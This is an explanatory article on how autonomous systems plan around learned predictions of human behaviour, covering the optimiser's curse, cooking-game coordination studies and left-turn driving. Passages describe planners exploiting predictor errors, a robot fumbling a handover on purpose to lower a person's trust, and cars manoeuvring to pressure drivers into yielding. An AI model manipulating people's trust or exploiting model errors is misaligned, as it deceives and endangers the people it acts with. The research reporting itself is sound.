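# Risks of planning against foundation-model predictions of human behaviour

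## How a machine plans with a model of people, and where that can fail

Some autonomous systems choose their actions by predicting how people will react. For example, whether a driverless car should change lanes on a busy road depends on the driver behind in the next lane, who might slow down to make room or hold speed and close the gap. Software that negotiates a price, picks the reply most likely to change a listener's mind, or helps someone write a letter can work the same way. One part of such a system, the *human predictor*, is a learned model that gives probabilities for what a person will do or say next, given the situation and the system's own action. Another part, the *planner*, compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. The human predictor can be a small model built for a single task or a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted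 or prompted for many tasks, including predicting people.

### The planning rule

Let *s* stand for the situation (the positions and speeds of the cars), *a* for an action open to the car, and *h* for a possible human response. The basic rule is to choose the action *a* that maximises

Σₕ p(h | s, a) × U(s, a, h)

p(h | s, a) is the human predictor's estimate of the probability of response *h* if the car takes action *a* in situation *s*. The utility, U, is a score the designers assign to each result, for example progress made minus penalties for hard braking and collisions. Σₕ sums over all the responses the person might give, so an action's total is its average utility, weighted by the probability of each response.

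Suppose merging scores 10 if the driver behind makes room and −100 if not, while waiting scores 2 either way. If the predicted chance that the driver makes room is 95%, merging has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the car merges. If the true chance is 90%, the expected score of merging is −1 and the car should have waited. The two options have equal expected scores when the chance is about 92.7%.

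It matters that the prediction p(h | s, a) depends on *a*, the machine's own action. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) asks, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Many predictors cannot answer this question. According to *INTERACT* (2026), which describes a driving planner, most existing models forecast other road users from past motion alone and ignore what the car intends to do. Planning around fixed forecasts tends to make a car too cautious, and sometimes it finds no acceptable move and stops. Making the forecast depend on the car's plan partly fixes this, but *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that the planner may then become too aggressive because it expects others to react by yielding.

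Planners carry out the rule in three main ways. One is to search at the moment of decision. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) did this in a simulated merging task in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. An optimiser adjusted the car's planned trajectory over a short horizon, querying the human predictor as it went. The car then took the first step of the plan, observed what the human driver did, and planned again.

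A method that takes less computation is to generate a limited number of candidates, run the predictor on each, and keep the one with the best score. The candidates are trajectories in driving, and can be draft replies in a system that argues with people.

The search can also take place before anyone uses the system. Designers have the assistant talk to a *user simulator*, a model that plays the human side of a conversation, and train the assistant with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The simulated user and the assistant exchanged up to five messages each, two language models graded the conversation from 0 to 10, and training moved the assistant towards replies that led to higher grades. An assistant trained this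 way need not compare predicted reactions when a real person writes to it, because the comparison happened during training, but the simulator's mistakes may have shaped how it behaves.

### Kinds of human predictor

Hand-written rational-choice models start from the assumption that people pursue goals, and researchers fit the details to data. In the noisy-rational version, which Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, describe as extremely popular in robotics, a person's probability of choosing *h* rises with its expected reward R(h):

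P(h) = exp(θ R(h)) / Σₖ exp(θ R(k))

The denominator sums over every action *k* open to the person, and θ is the rationality coefficient. At θ = 0 the modelled person chooses at random, and as θ grows they choose the best option more reliably.

No value of θ makes an inferior action the most likely one, which is a limitation because people facing risk often prefer the inferior action. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 drivers to imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Stopping would mean a late penalty, while accelerating risked a $500 fine for running a red light. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better bet, yet more of them chose to stop. In another of their studies, people and a robot arm stacked cups together. As the Stanford AI Lab describes it, a stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while a riskier one earned 105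 but fell about 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Three quarters of participants built the stable tower. A robot planning with the noisy-rational model reached for the wrong cup and had to undo its move. The teams were faster when the robot instead used a model that distorts probabilities and rewards the way people tend to.

Behaviour cloning drops the assumption about goals and trains a model to copy recorded human actions. Swamy and colleagues' cloned driver was a network of three layers with 128 units each, which is tiny by current standards and not a foundation model. It predicted the human driver's next moves from the recent movements of both cars and the robot car's plan.

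A prompted language model can simulate people without any recordings from the task. The designer tells a foundation model to play a customer or a student, perhaps with a goal and a personality, and treats its output as the human response. The method is popular largely because it is easy, but the simulated people tend to be cooperative and orderly. *OdysSim* (2026) compared simulators with real people on 165 retail and airline customer-service tasks and found that some of the models most heavily tuned as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the worst at imitating people.

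Designers can instead fine-tune a foundation model on human data, which amounts to behaviour cloning that starts from a far larger model. Suh and colleagues built two simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter language model, one by prompting it to role-play and the other by fine-tuning it on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They trained an assistant against each simulator and tested the assistants with 283 participants. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original assistant, while the one trained against the role-playing simulator won 50.6%, no detectable improvement. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference came from how the simulator was made.

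### Four recurring failures

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations or people in a predictor's training data and those it meets in use. The planner can cause it. Swamy and colleagues trained their cloned driver on encounters in which the robot car kept a constant speed, so the human driver had little to react to. The test called for the car to cut in ahead of the driver, who would slow down if it did. The predictor did not forecast that reaction, and the car let the driver pass and merged behind. Gathering fresh data with the planner in control did not help either, because a car that never tries to cut in never records anyone making room. (The human drivers here were themselves simulated.)

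*Predictor exploitation* means choosing actions that score well because the model predicting human behaviour is wrong about them. It can happen without anyone intending it, because ranking actions by score can favour a dangerous manoeuvre as readily as a good one if the predictor misses the danger. Suh and colleagues looked for exploitation by pairing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. Assistants trained with role-playing models did nearly as well as the best assistant when paired with role-playing models, but fell further behind it when paired with the fine-tuned simulator. Unfamiliarity alone could produce the same pattern, so the test does not cleanly separate exploitation from distribution shift. If many systems use a *shared predictor*, meaning one predictor or several with similar errors, they will fail in the same situations.

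A *homogenised human model* is a predictor whose simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer a personality questionnaire as 1,144 different characters. One model gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time, and adding characters did little to close the gap with real respondents. A homogenised model can still give varied answers overall, because it mostly loses the differences between people who share a description. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a description of the respondent accounted for 19% of the variance in people's answers and about 70% in the answers of two language models, even though the models varied more than people did on some items. A planner working from a homogenised model may treat one typical reaction as nearly certain.

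The last failure is to confuse *conditional prediction*, which concerns what people did when an action appeared in past data, with *interventional prediction*, which concerns what they will do if the system itself takes that action. The planning rule needs interventional prediction. Human drivers often cut in after seeing the driver behind ease off, so recordings link cutting in with the other driver making room. A car that cuts in without any such sign may get a different response. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the two predictions coincide if the model has the full state and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. Traffic recordings are rarely enough to establish that these conditions hold.

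### The optimiser's curse

Ordinary random error is enough to cause predictor exploitation, even when the predictor is not badly flawed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why in an analysis of decisions in general.

Suppose a car compares ten ways of merging, each with a true value of 0. Prediction errors shift each score by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the planner picks the highest of the ten, which is the one with the most favourable error. That score is about 1.54 on average, so the chosen merge falls short of its predicted value by an average of about 1.54.

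More search makes this worse, because each added action is another draw from the same distribution of errors and might have an extreme one. With 100 actions, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With 1,000, it appears to be worth about 3.24, which follows from the exact integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), though its true value is still 0. The growth slows as actions are added. Going from 10 actions to 100 adds 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73.

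An inflated estimate does not always lead to a bad decision, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all ten merges are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score does no harm. The harm comes when the car compares the inflated score with an option whose value is well known. Suppose waiting is worth exactly 1, which is more than any merge is worth. If the car considers only one merge, the chance that an error lifts its score above 1 is about 16%. With ten merges, the chance that at least one score exceeds 1 is about 82%, and with 100 it is almost certain. A car that considers more merges therefore chooses wrongly more often, even though its predictor is no worse.

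These figures rest on assumptions that favour a large effect, including that the options' true values are equal. When some options are better than others, the one that looks best is more often the best, and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case were too low, and they replaced them in *Correction to* (2007). With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

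The calculation also treats the errors as independent. If a model of human behaviour is wrong about one trajectory, it will probably be wrong in the same direction about a nearly identical one, so 1,000 small variations on a single merge give far fewer than 1,000 separate chances for an error to make a plan look better than it is. This correlation reduces the disappointment.

The effect has the same direction without either assumption, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows. The proof compares the chosen action with the one that is truly best. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high, because otherwise the planner would not have picked it, and its true value is no higher. The planner therefore overestimates the chosen action by at least as much as the truly best one. If the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate for the truly best action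 averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

It is generous to assume that a model of people gives unbiased estimates. A model may consistently make the same error, such as wrongly predicting that drivers will yield in some rare configuration, and a wide search may well find that configuration. To correct for random error, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior expectation, moving less reliable estimates further towards it, and then choose by the adjusted values. Ben-Haim objects that, in practice, somebody has to supply the probability distributions. For a model of people, that means knowing how far to trust its predictions for each action, including actions that nobody in the training data took.

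### How accurate a human predictor needs to be

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a human model has to be accurate only about the aspects of behaviour that affect the interaction's success, by which they mean safety, performance and the person's satisfaction. In one of their examples, a robot made tea with a person, and the work went well if the person quickly understood what the robot was about to do. A model of that understanding helped, while a model of arm movements would have added nothing. In another example, a robot handed over dishes, and there the model needed to cover arm movements.

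The merging example works the same way. If the true chance of the driver making room is 99% and the predictor puts it at 95%, the car merges in either case and the error makes no difference. But if the predictor says 95% when the true chance is 90%, an error of about the same size crosses the break-even point, and the car merges when it should not.

Markkula and Dogar contrast two driving tasks. For following another car in lane, a simple model that keeps speed and braking within normal human ranges may be almost enough, but it must include occasional late reactions and violent stops, or the planner will not be defensive enough. For merging, the model must also represent how drivers hold to goals over time, signal their intentions by indicator or lane position, and make room for one another according to local custom. Markkula and Dogar offer this list as a hypothesis still to be tested.

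Simulations by Swamy and colleagues lend the argument some support. They tested a rational-choice predictor on an aggressive driver who wanted to stay ahead of the robot car. The predictor wrongly forecast that the driver would slow down, so the car merged in front, and over the whole run the car earned more reward than it did with the cloned driver. The planner looked only a short way ahead, and the predictor's error happened to offset that fault. Swamy and colleagues expect that the two faults could just as well compound each other in a different environment, so the result is not a good reason to worry less about accuracy. It does show that a predictor's average error on recorded data is a weak guide to how well a car will drive with it.

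This is a particular difficulty for machine-learned predictors. A hand-written model has explicit assumptions about people, so an engineer can ask which of them the task depends on. A learned model may capture the aspects of behaviour that matter, but Markkula and Dogar point out that engineers cannot tell from the model which ones they are. They argue that nobody can know whether the model is fit for its purpose until separate research has identified those aspects.

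## A cooking game and a table-clearing robot: planning around a modelled partner

Software has beaten expert players at Go and other competitive games after training largely against other programs, often earlier versions of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that this works because the games are competitive. A program that prepares for its opponent's best move does at least as well when a human opponent plays a worse one. When two players share a score, a mistake by either one lowers the score for both. In one of the paper's small examples, a machine picks the option that would earn the pair 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but the partner chooses wrongly and the pair earns 1, the lowest score available. A machine that works with people therefore needs to predict what they will actually do.

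### Cloned cooks

To measure how much such predictions help, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Two cooks move around a grid and work together to make soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A game lasts 400 steps and takes place in one of five kitchen layouts.

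The human predictor was a small network with two layers of 64 units, not a foundation model. It learned by behaviour cloning on recordings of pairs of people playing the game, with 12 to 17 games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues split the recordings at random into two sets and trained a clone on each. They used one clone to build agents and the other to play the human's part in testing. These agents were therefore tested with a partner they had never played with, but both clones came from the same pool of players and probably resembled each other more than either resembled a new person.

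Some of the agents had no information about people. The self-play agent trained by reinforcement learning with a copy of itself as its partner. In population training, three agents learned by playing with one another, and an altered copy of the best one periodically replaced the worst. A joint planner computed the best plan for both cooks, took its own first step, observed what the partner did and then replanned.

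Two other agents used the training clone. One learned by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. The other was a planner that searched for its best moves given the clone's predicted moves.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the test clone, they struggled to match even the training clone, which only imitated people. The agent trained with the training clone outscored the self-play and population agents, and its score was closer to that of a benchmark agent trained with the test clone.

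In most kitchens, an agent trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well and let the clone earn the points. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually introducing the clone.

### A planner that treats the likeliest move as certain

Planning needed so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two of the five kitchens. A planner with an exact model of the test clone did well with it, but the same planner did much worse with that partner when it used the training clone as its model. The two cooks then often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned few or no points.

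The loops came from a shortcut. To keep the search manageable, the planner ignored the clone's probabilities and assumed that the partner would always make its likeliest move. The planning rule from the previous section averages over all the responses a person might give. Here it shrinks to a single response, and the planner picks the action *a* that maximises

U(s, a, h\*), where h\* is the response *h* with the highest p(h | s, a)

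In the merging example, a 60% chance that the driver behind makes room would be treated as certain. Merging would appear to score 10, but its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34.

In these tests the partner always made its most likely move, so the planner that had the test clone predicted every step correctly, and considering only the most likely move did no harm. The planner that had the training clone was wrong wherever the two clones' most likely moves differed. Suppose the cooks meet in a narrow passage, and the planner waits because it predicts that the partner will back out, but the partner stays put. Since the kitchen hasn't changed and neither cook acts randomly, the planner makes the same prediction and waits again, and the partner stays put again. A planner that allowed for the less likely move might have found a way round.

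The agent trained by reinforcement learning used the same training clone and did well with the test clone. During training, the clone chose moves according to their predicted probabilities, so the agent also practised with less likely moves. But the test clone varied its moves too, which is enough to break many deadlocks, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning copes better with a wrong predictor in general. Carroll and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way will exploit a clone's errors in situations outside the recordings.

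### Sixty real players

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: the self-play agent, the population agent or the one trained with the clone. Neither planner took part, so the loops were observed only between programs, and a person stuck in a passage might have moved.

| Kitchen | What it demands | The clone-trained agent with real players |
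|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a small space | Beat the other agents, and pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work to suit each cook's position | Beat both from one starting position; from the other, it had learned to leave most of the work to its partner |
| Coordination Ring | Moving round a shared loop | Beat the other agents, and pairs of people |
| Forced Coordination | Relying on each other, since neither cook can serve a soup alone | Less successful |
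| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them round | Less successful |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the clone-trained agent did less well in the last two kitchens because the clone was a very poor model of people there. Over all five kitchens, the agent scored significantly higher than each of the others. That analysis excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, its advantage over the population agent remained significant, but its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

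The advantage was also smaller than with the test clone, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people could learn to keep clear. The clone did not learn during a game, so training with it gave an agent no practice with partners who do. Years later, *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) described a rigid self-play agent in the same game that left people avoiding collisions when they should have been cooperating.

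### A language model's predictions of trust

In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) tried to replace recordings of people with a foundation model's predictions of how a person would respond to a robot. They used text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and the smaller open model FLAN-T5-XXL, both far less capable than current models.

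The procedure predicts the person's actions by asking a language model multiple-choice questions. A program writes out the rules of the task, what the robot and the person have done so far, and the action the robot is considering. It then asks the model what the person will do, for instance "A. intervene" or "B. stay put". The model assigns a probability to each letter, and these probabilities serve as p(h | s, a). A standard planning algorithm uses them to find the robot's actions with the highest expected total reward. Unlike the planner in the cooking game, this algorithm keeps the probabilities.

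Zhang and Soh first tried this on a simulated table-clearing task from earlier research. A robot removes three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table, one at a time. Each time, the person can let the robot continue or step in and take the object. If the robot succeeds, it earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the person steps in, it earns nothing. It would lose 4 points for dropping the can and 9 for dropping the glass. The robot never drops anything, but the person does not know that, so the robot has to earn enough trust for the person to let it take the glass.

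The total would be 8 if the person never stepped in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the planner with the best GPT-3.5 prompt averaged 6.17, the same as a planner with a custom model of trust. FLAN-T5 averaged between 5.94 and 6.10, depending on the wording of the prompt. The people were also simulated, so the result shows only that the language model could replace the custom model when planning around those simulated people.

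In the second experiment, a robot arm passed dirty utensils to a real person who was washing up. Each successful handover earned 1 point. The robot could hand over a spatula, a whisk and scissors, but, unknown to participants, it always dropped the knife, which lost 10 points and ended the task. The robot could also fumble a handover on purpose, losing 1 point, to make the person trust it less.

For safety, the 65 participants watched videos of the robot and chose their responses in a survey. One group saw a short-sighted plan that ignored trust, in which the robot passed the spatula, whisk, scissors and knife in that order. The other group saw the plan made with GPT-3.5, which had the robot fumble the scissors if a participant accepted the spatula and the whisk. Of the 20 people who saw the fumble, 18 then chose to fetch the knife themselves. In total, 9 of 32 people let the robot pass the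 knife under the GPT-3.5 plan, compared with 21 of 33 under the short-sighted plan. The average scores were −1.88 and −4.24 respectively, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.042).

The language model was wrong about five of those nine people. They had declined the robot's help with the whisk, and the model predicted that they would not trust it with the knife either, so the plan had the robot offer the knife next. All five accepted. They explained that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's was shorter and looked harder to grip. The prompt did not describe the shapes of the handles. The robot offered the knife at that moment only because the prediction was wrong, which makes this a small case of predictor exploitation with real people.

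The gain over the short-sighted plan is also weak evidence that the language model predicts people well. The short-sighted plan had no model of trust, and a hand-written rule to fumble the scissors once might have done as well. In Zhang and Soh's separate tests of prediction, both language models came close to specialised models on average error but were poor at judging space. They had rated a robot's cleaning as acceptable in 56 cases where it would clearly have intruded on someone. When asked directly whether it intruded, both models were wrong in all 56 cases, though GPT-3.5 got 15 right when told to reason step by step. Rewording the prompt cut FLAN-T5's error in predicting trust by about a fifth. Zhang and Soh conclude that language models may suit broad choices such as whether to accept help, and that other models should handle shape and movement.

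More recent models can also miss how people's behaviour depends on circumstances. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested small open models on a repeated game in which each player is tempted to betray the other, although both do better if both cooperate. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. A planner that relied on such a model would assign little value to building a lasting relationship.

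### Training with more varied partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested training an agent with many imperfect models of people, which together might cover what real people do. They also suggested having the agent work out during play what kind of partner it has, and training a single agent to play in every possible kitchen. Researchers have since tried versions of all of these ideas, mostly with simulated partners and no recordings of people. The agents discussed here are small networks trained for the game, not foundation models, and the collection of simulated partners takes the place of a human predictor.

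*PopGen* (2026) suggests why variety in training partners might matter. It paired agents with a simulated cook that fetched dishes and served soup but never handled onions. The self-play agent had also learned to fetch dishes, and it put no onions in the pot. An agent trained with PopGen's more varied partners put in about five per game.

Recent studies have tested such agents with people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorted simulated partners into types by how they played, then trained an agent to respond to each type. During a game, the agent keeps a weight *w* for each type. After every move by the partner, it updates the weights in two steps:

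w ← w × p(move | type)^η, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

w ← (1 − α) × w + α / K

K is the number of types, η sets how quickly the agent learns, and α is a small share of the weight that the agent spreads evenly over all types. Suppose two types have equal weight, and one gave the partner's move a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2. With η = 1 and α = 0.1, their weights become 0.77 and 0.23. The agent acts on the type with the largest weight, so it again relies on the most likely case, but it reconsiders that choice at every step. The evenly spread share keeps each type's weight high enough for the agent to return to that type later. When the researchers swapped one simulated partner for another halfway through a game, a version of the agent without that share failed to adjust and scored lower.

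In a test with 119 human participants, the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than two other agents trained on the same kind of simulated partners. Its developers caution that it can adapt only to people who play somewhat like its training partners. In simulation, it did worse than the simplest of the three agents in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a soup alone.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent learned by self-play in a huge range of computer-generated kitchens. With 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen, it outscored fictitious co-play, a standard method that trains an agent with partners saved at several stages of their learning, so that some are skilled and others clumsy. An agent can therefore learn to work with people without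 training with varied partners. Jha and colleagues' agent scored less than E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict its moves, and which had trained in the test kitchens. But people rated Jha and colleagues' agent more highly than E3T and collided with it less. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to people loses points when those people play badly.

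Varying both kitchens and partners did better still. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of partners across many generated kitchens, then trained an agent with those partners while teaching it to predict what would happen next in the game. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, the agent scored significantly higher than five other methods, including Jha and colleagues' and four that had trained in the test kitchens, though the five did not include E3T.

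The winning agent's partners were less varied than those of a rival method designed to produce variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each collection acted in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identically. Their own partners averaged 0.30, and the rival's averaged 0.43. A higher score need not mean better preparation for people, because a partner can act unusually in ways that no person would. The winning method also differed from its rivals in its range of kitchens and its prediction task, so the study does not isolate the effect of partner variety on performance with people.

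Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that partner variety is not enough. Their method also rewards an agent for actions that make a teammate's useful next step more likely, such as leaving an onion within reach. They tested it with 30 people, some playing alone with the agent and others in teams of two people and one agent. The method significantly outperformed two methods based on partner variety in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. People still trusted the agent less than their human teammates.

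People also remain harder for agents to work with than other programs are. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a range of deliberately imperfect partners, but they generally scored lower with 40 human players than with other agents. The paper attributes this to the players' differing experience with the game.

The tests with people show that better training partners and kitchens have reduced the problem but not removed it. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because nearly all the evidence comes from short rounds of one game. The studies by Jha and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Sheng and Paleja also did not have people play with an agent trained on cloned humans, the approach that won in 2019. They show progress over other methods that use no human recordings, but they don't establish whether varied simulated partners can replace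 data from people.

### Partners built on language models

An agent built on a language model needs no training with partners, which may help it work with unfamiliar ones. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning do much worse with new partners, while language-model agents maintain their performance. However, that comparison involves only programs, and studies with people have produced conflicting results on how much a language model benefits from reasoning about its partner.

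*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) tested an *Overcooked* agent that used GPT-4o-mini to infer a person's habits and plans from their moves. With 68 participants, the agent averaged 112 points in one kitchen and 161 in another, compared with 103 and 152 without the inference step. Both differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. In the second kitchen, people preferred the version without the inference step, perhaps because that version did more of the work.

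*DPMT* (2025) found a far larger effect. Its agent used a large model to reason about the partner's knowledge, working preferences and intentions, while a small, fast model chose the actions. Without this reasoning, average ratings from 30 participants fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 2, and scores fell too. Part of the drop may come from losing the large model's help in general, not just its reasoning about the partner, because the small model then acted alone. In the GPT-4o-mini study, by contrast, a hand-written controller kept the agent cooking either way.

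These agents have to act within moments, so researchers often choose small models. A robot study from August 2026, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, used GPT-5.4 nano for this reason, in a pilot with only five people. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do with more time. *ToM2Vec* (2026) reports that language-model agents often settle on one account of what their partner will do and ignore the alternatives, much as the planner in the cooking game considered only the most likely move.

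Language models can also play the human's part in tests, but the results can be misleading. Sheng and Paleja had GPT-5-mini play *Overcooked* with agreeable, extraverted and neurotic personalities. In a two-player kitchen that required a long chain of steps, their agent scored 107% more with these simulated partners than an agent trained to work with varied partners. With real people in the same kitchen, its advantage was 16%.

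## A left turn across traffic: how a planner misreads its own influence on drivers

A car that misjudges an oncoming driver may cause a collision, whereas two cooks who misjudge each other in a narrow passage lose points. Suppose an automated car needs to turn left across a road on which oncoming traffic has priority. Half of oncoming drivers will slow down and let a car that needs to turn go first, and the rest will keep going. Turning scores 10 if the driver yields and −40 if not, where the −40 reflects hard braking and the risk of a crash. Waiting for a gap scores 2.

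### A car that never finds a safe moment

A planner can forecast traffic as if its own car were not there. Oncoming drivers mostly hold their speed when nobody is trying to turn, so this planner predicts a score close to −40 for turning and waits. It makes the same forecast for each driver that follows, so on a busy road it may never turn.

Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described it in robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops.

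More accurate forecasts do not help if they still leave out the robot's influence. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, make the point with a best case. Let J(f) be the cost of a path *f* for the robot, and suppose the planner learns exactly where everybody will walk before it has to choose. Its expected cost is then

E[min over *f* of J(f)]

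No planner working from uncertain forecasts of the same crowd can do better on average. Even that performance isn't good enough in a dense crowd, because people walk too close together for a robot to fit between them. Pedestrians get through because others make room for them, but in these forecasts nobody makes room for the robot.

Trautman and Patel also present results from real crowds, though these used small statistical models of walking paths, not foundation models. A planner that ignored its own influence was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while one that expected people and the robot to avoid each other was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. Above 0.8 people per square metre, every planner consistently failed, and people steering the robot by remote control also found such crowds extremely difficult.

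### A car that expects the driver to fit its plan

Including the robot's influence can cause the opposite mistake. Trautman and Patel warn against a model in which everyone gives way to any path the robot picks. A planner using such a model would act as if it controlled the crowd, making the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. They recommend a joint model, which treats the robot as one more pedestrian and gives probabilities for everyone's paths together.

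A joint model can still mislead a planner that searches it badly. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner that used a joint model to choose the paths of both cars. Its search favoured pairs of paths that were plausible and took the robot car to its goal. At the left turn, the best such pair has the robot car turning and the oncoming driver yielding, for a score of 10. The planner then turns and relies on the driver to yield. It treats the most convenient of the driver's plausible moves as certain, whereas the planner in the cooking game treated its partner's most likely move that way.

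### Planning a response to each reaction

A human driver in this position often edges forward, watches the oncoming car, and turns only if it slows. *Contingency planning* produces behaviour of this kind. The planner chooses a first move together with a response to each thing the driver might do next. If *a₁* is the first move, *h* the driver's reaction and *a₂* the car's second move, the planner picks the *a₁* that maximises

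Σₕ p(h | s, a₁) × [max over a₂ of U(s, a₁, h, a₂)]

The second choice is inside the sum because the car will have seen *h* before making it. Suppose edging forward lowers the score by 2 points. The plan then scores 8 if the driver yields and 0 if not, for an average of 4. That is better than waiting, which scores 2, or turning at once, which averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15.

Rhinehart and colleagues compared these ways of planning in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each planner attempted three manoeuvres, 30 times per manoeuvre, at places not in the training data. The table shows the number of attempts in which the car finished as quickly as an expert would and had no near-collision.

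| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits in advance to one path | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Chooses both cars' paths | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Plans a response to each reaction | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

At the left turn, the planner that committed to one path always let the oncoming car pass first, even with the equivalent of a perfect predictor, because no single path was both quick and safe when the driver might or might not yield. The planner that chose both cars' paths had a near-collision every time the driver did not yield. It used the same learned predictor as the contingency planner, so the difference between their results, 9 and 28, came from the planning. That predictor was a neural network trained for these manoeuvres, not a foundation model.

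The other drivers in this test followed the same scripts that had generated the training data. In those data, the robot car sometimes continued its turn when the other driver had not yielded, so the predictor could learn what happens next. Human drivers seldom do this, so a predictor trained on recordings of them has few examples to learn from.

### Cars that plan to influence drivers

Edging into a junction gathers information, but it also pressures the oncoming driver to decide. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a car plan such effects. They predicted the driver's behaviour with a rational-choice model, not a foundation model, and inferred the driver's goals from driving data using inverse reinforcement learning.

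The car merged in front of people to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. The planner chose these manoeuvres because the predictor forecast that they would work; nobody had programmed them as signals. A user study suggested that people did respond as intended. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added actions that reveal what sort of driver the other person is, such as inching forward at an intersection.

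The more a planner relies on influencing other drivers, the more it matters that the predictor estimates that influence correctly. Recordings of human driving can make the planner's influence look much larger than it is.

### Why recordings exaggerate the car's influence

Return to the left turn, where half of oncoming drivers will yield. Suppose human drivers who want to turn can see whether the oncoming car is slowing. They turn 90% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it is not. In 100 recorded encounters, the average result would be:

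| | Human driver turned | Human driver waited |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming driver yielded | 45 | 5 |
| Oncoming driver did not yield | 5 | 45 |

The oncoming driver yielded in 45 of the 50 turns, so the conditional prediction is

P(yield | turn) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now an automated car turns without regard to what the oncoming driver is doing. Its turn does not change which drivers were going to yield, so it meets a yielding driver half the time. In the notation of causal inference, where *do* marks an action that somebody imposes from outside, the interventional prediction is

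P(yield | do(turn)) = 0.5

A planner with the conditional prediction gives turning a score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and turns, since waiting scores 2. The true expected score of turning is −15. Even if the planner also considered edging forward, and scored it correctly at 4, it would still turn at once.

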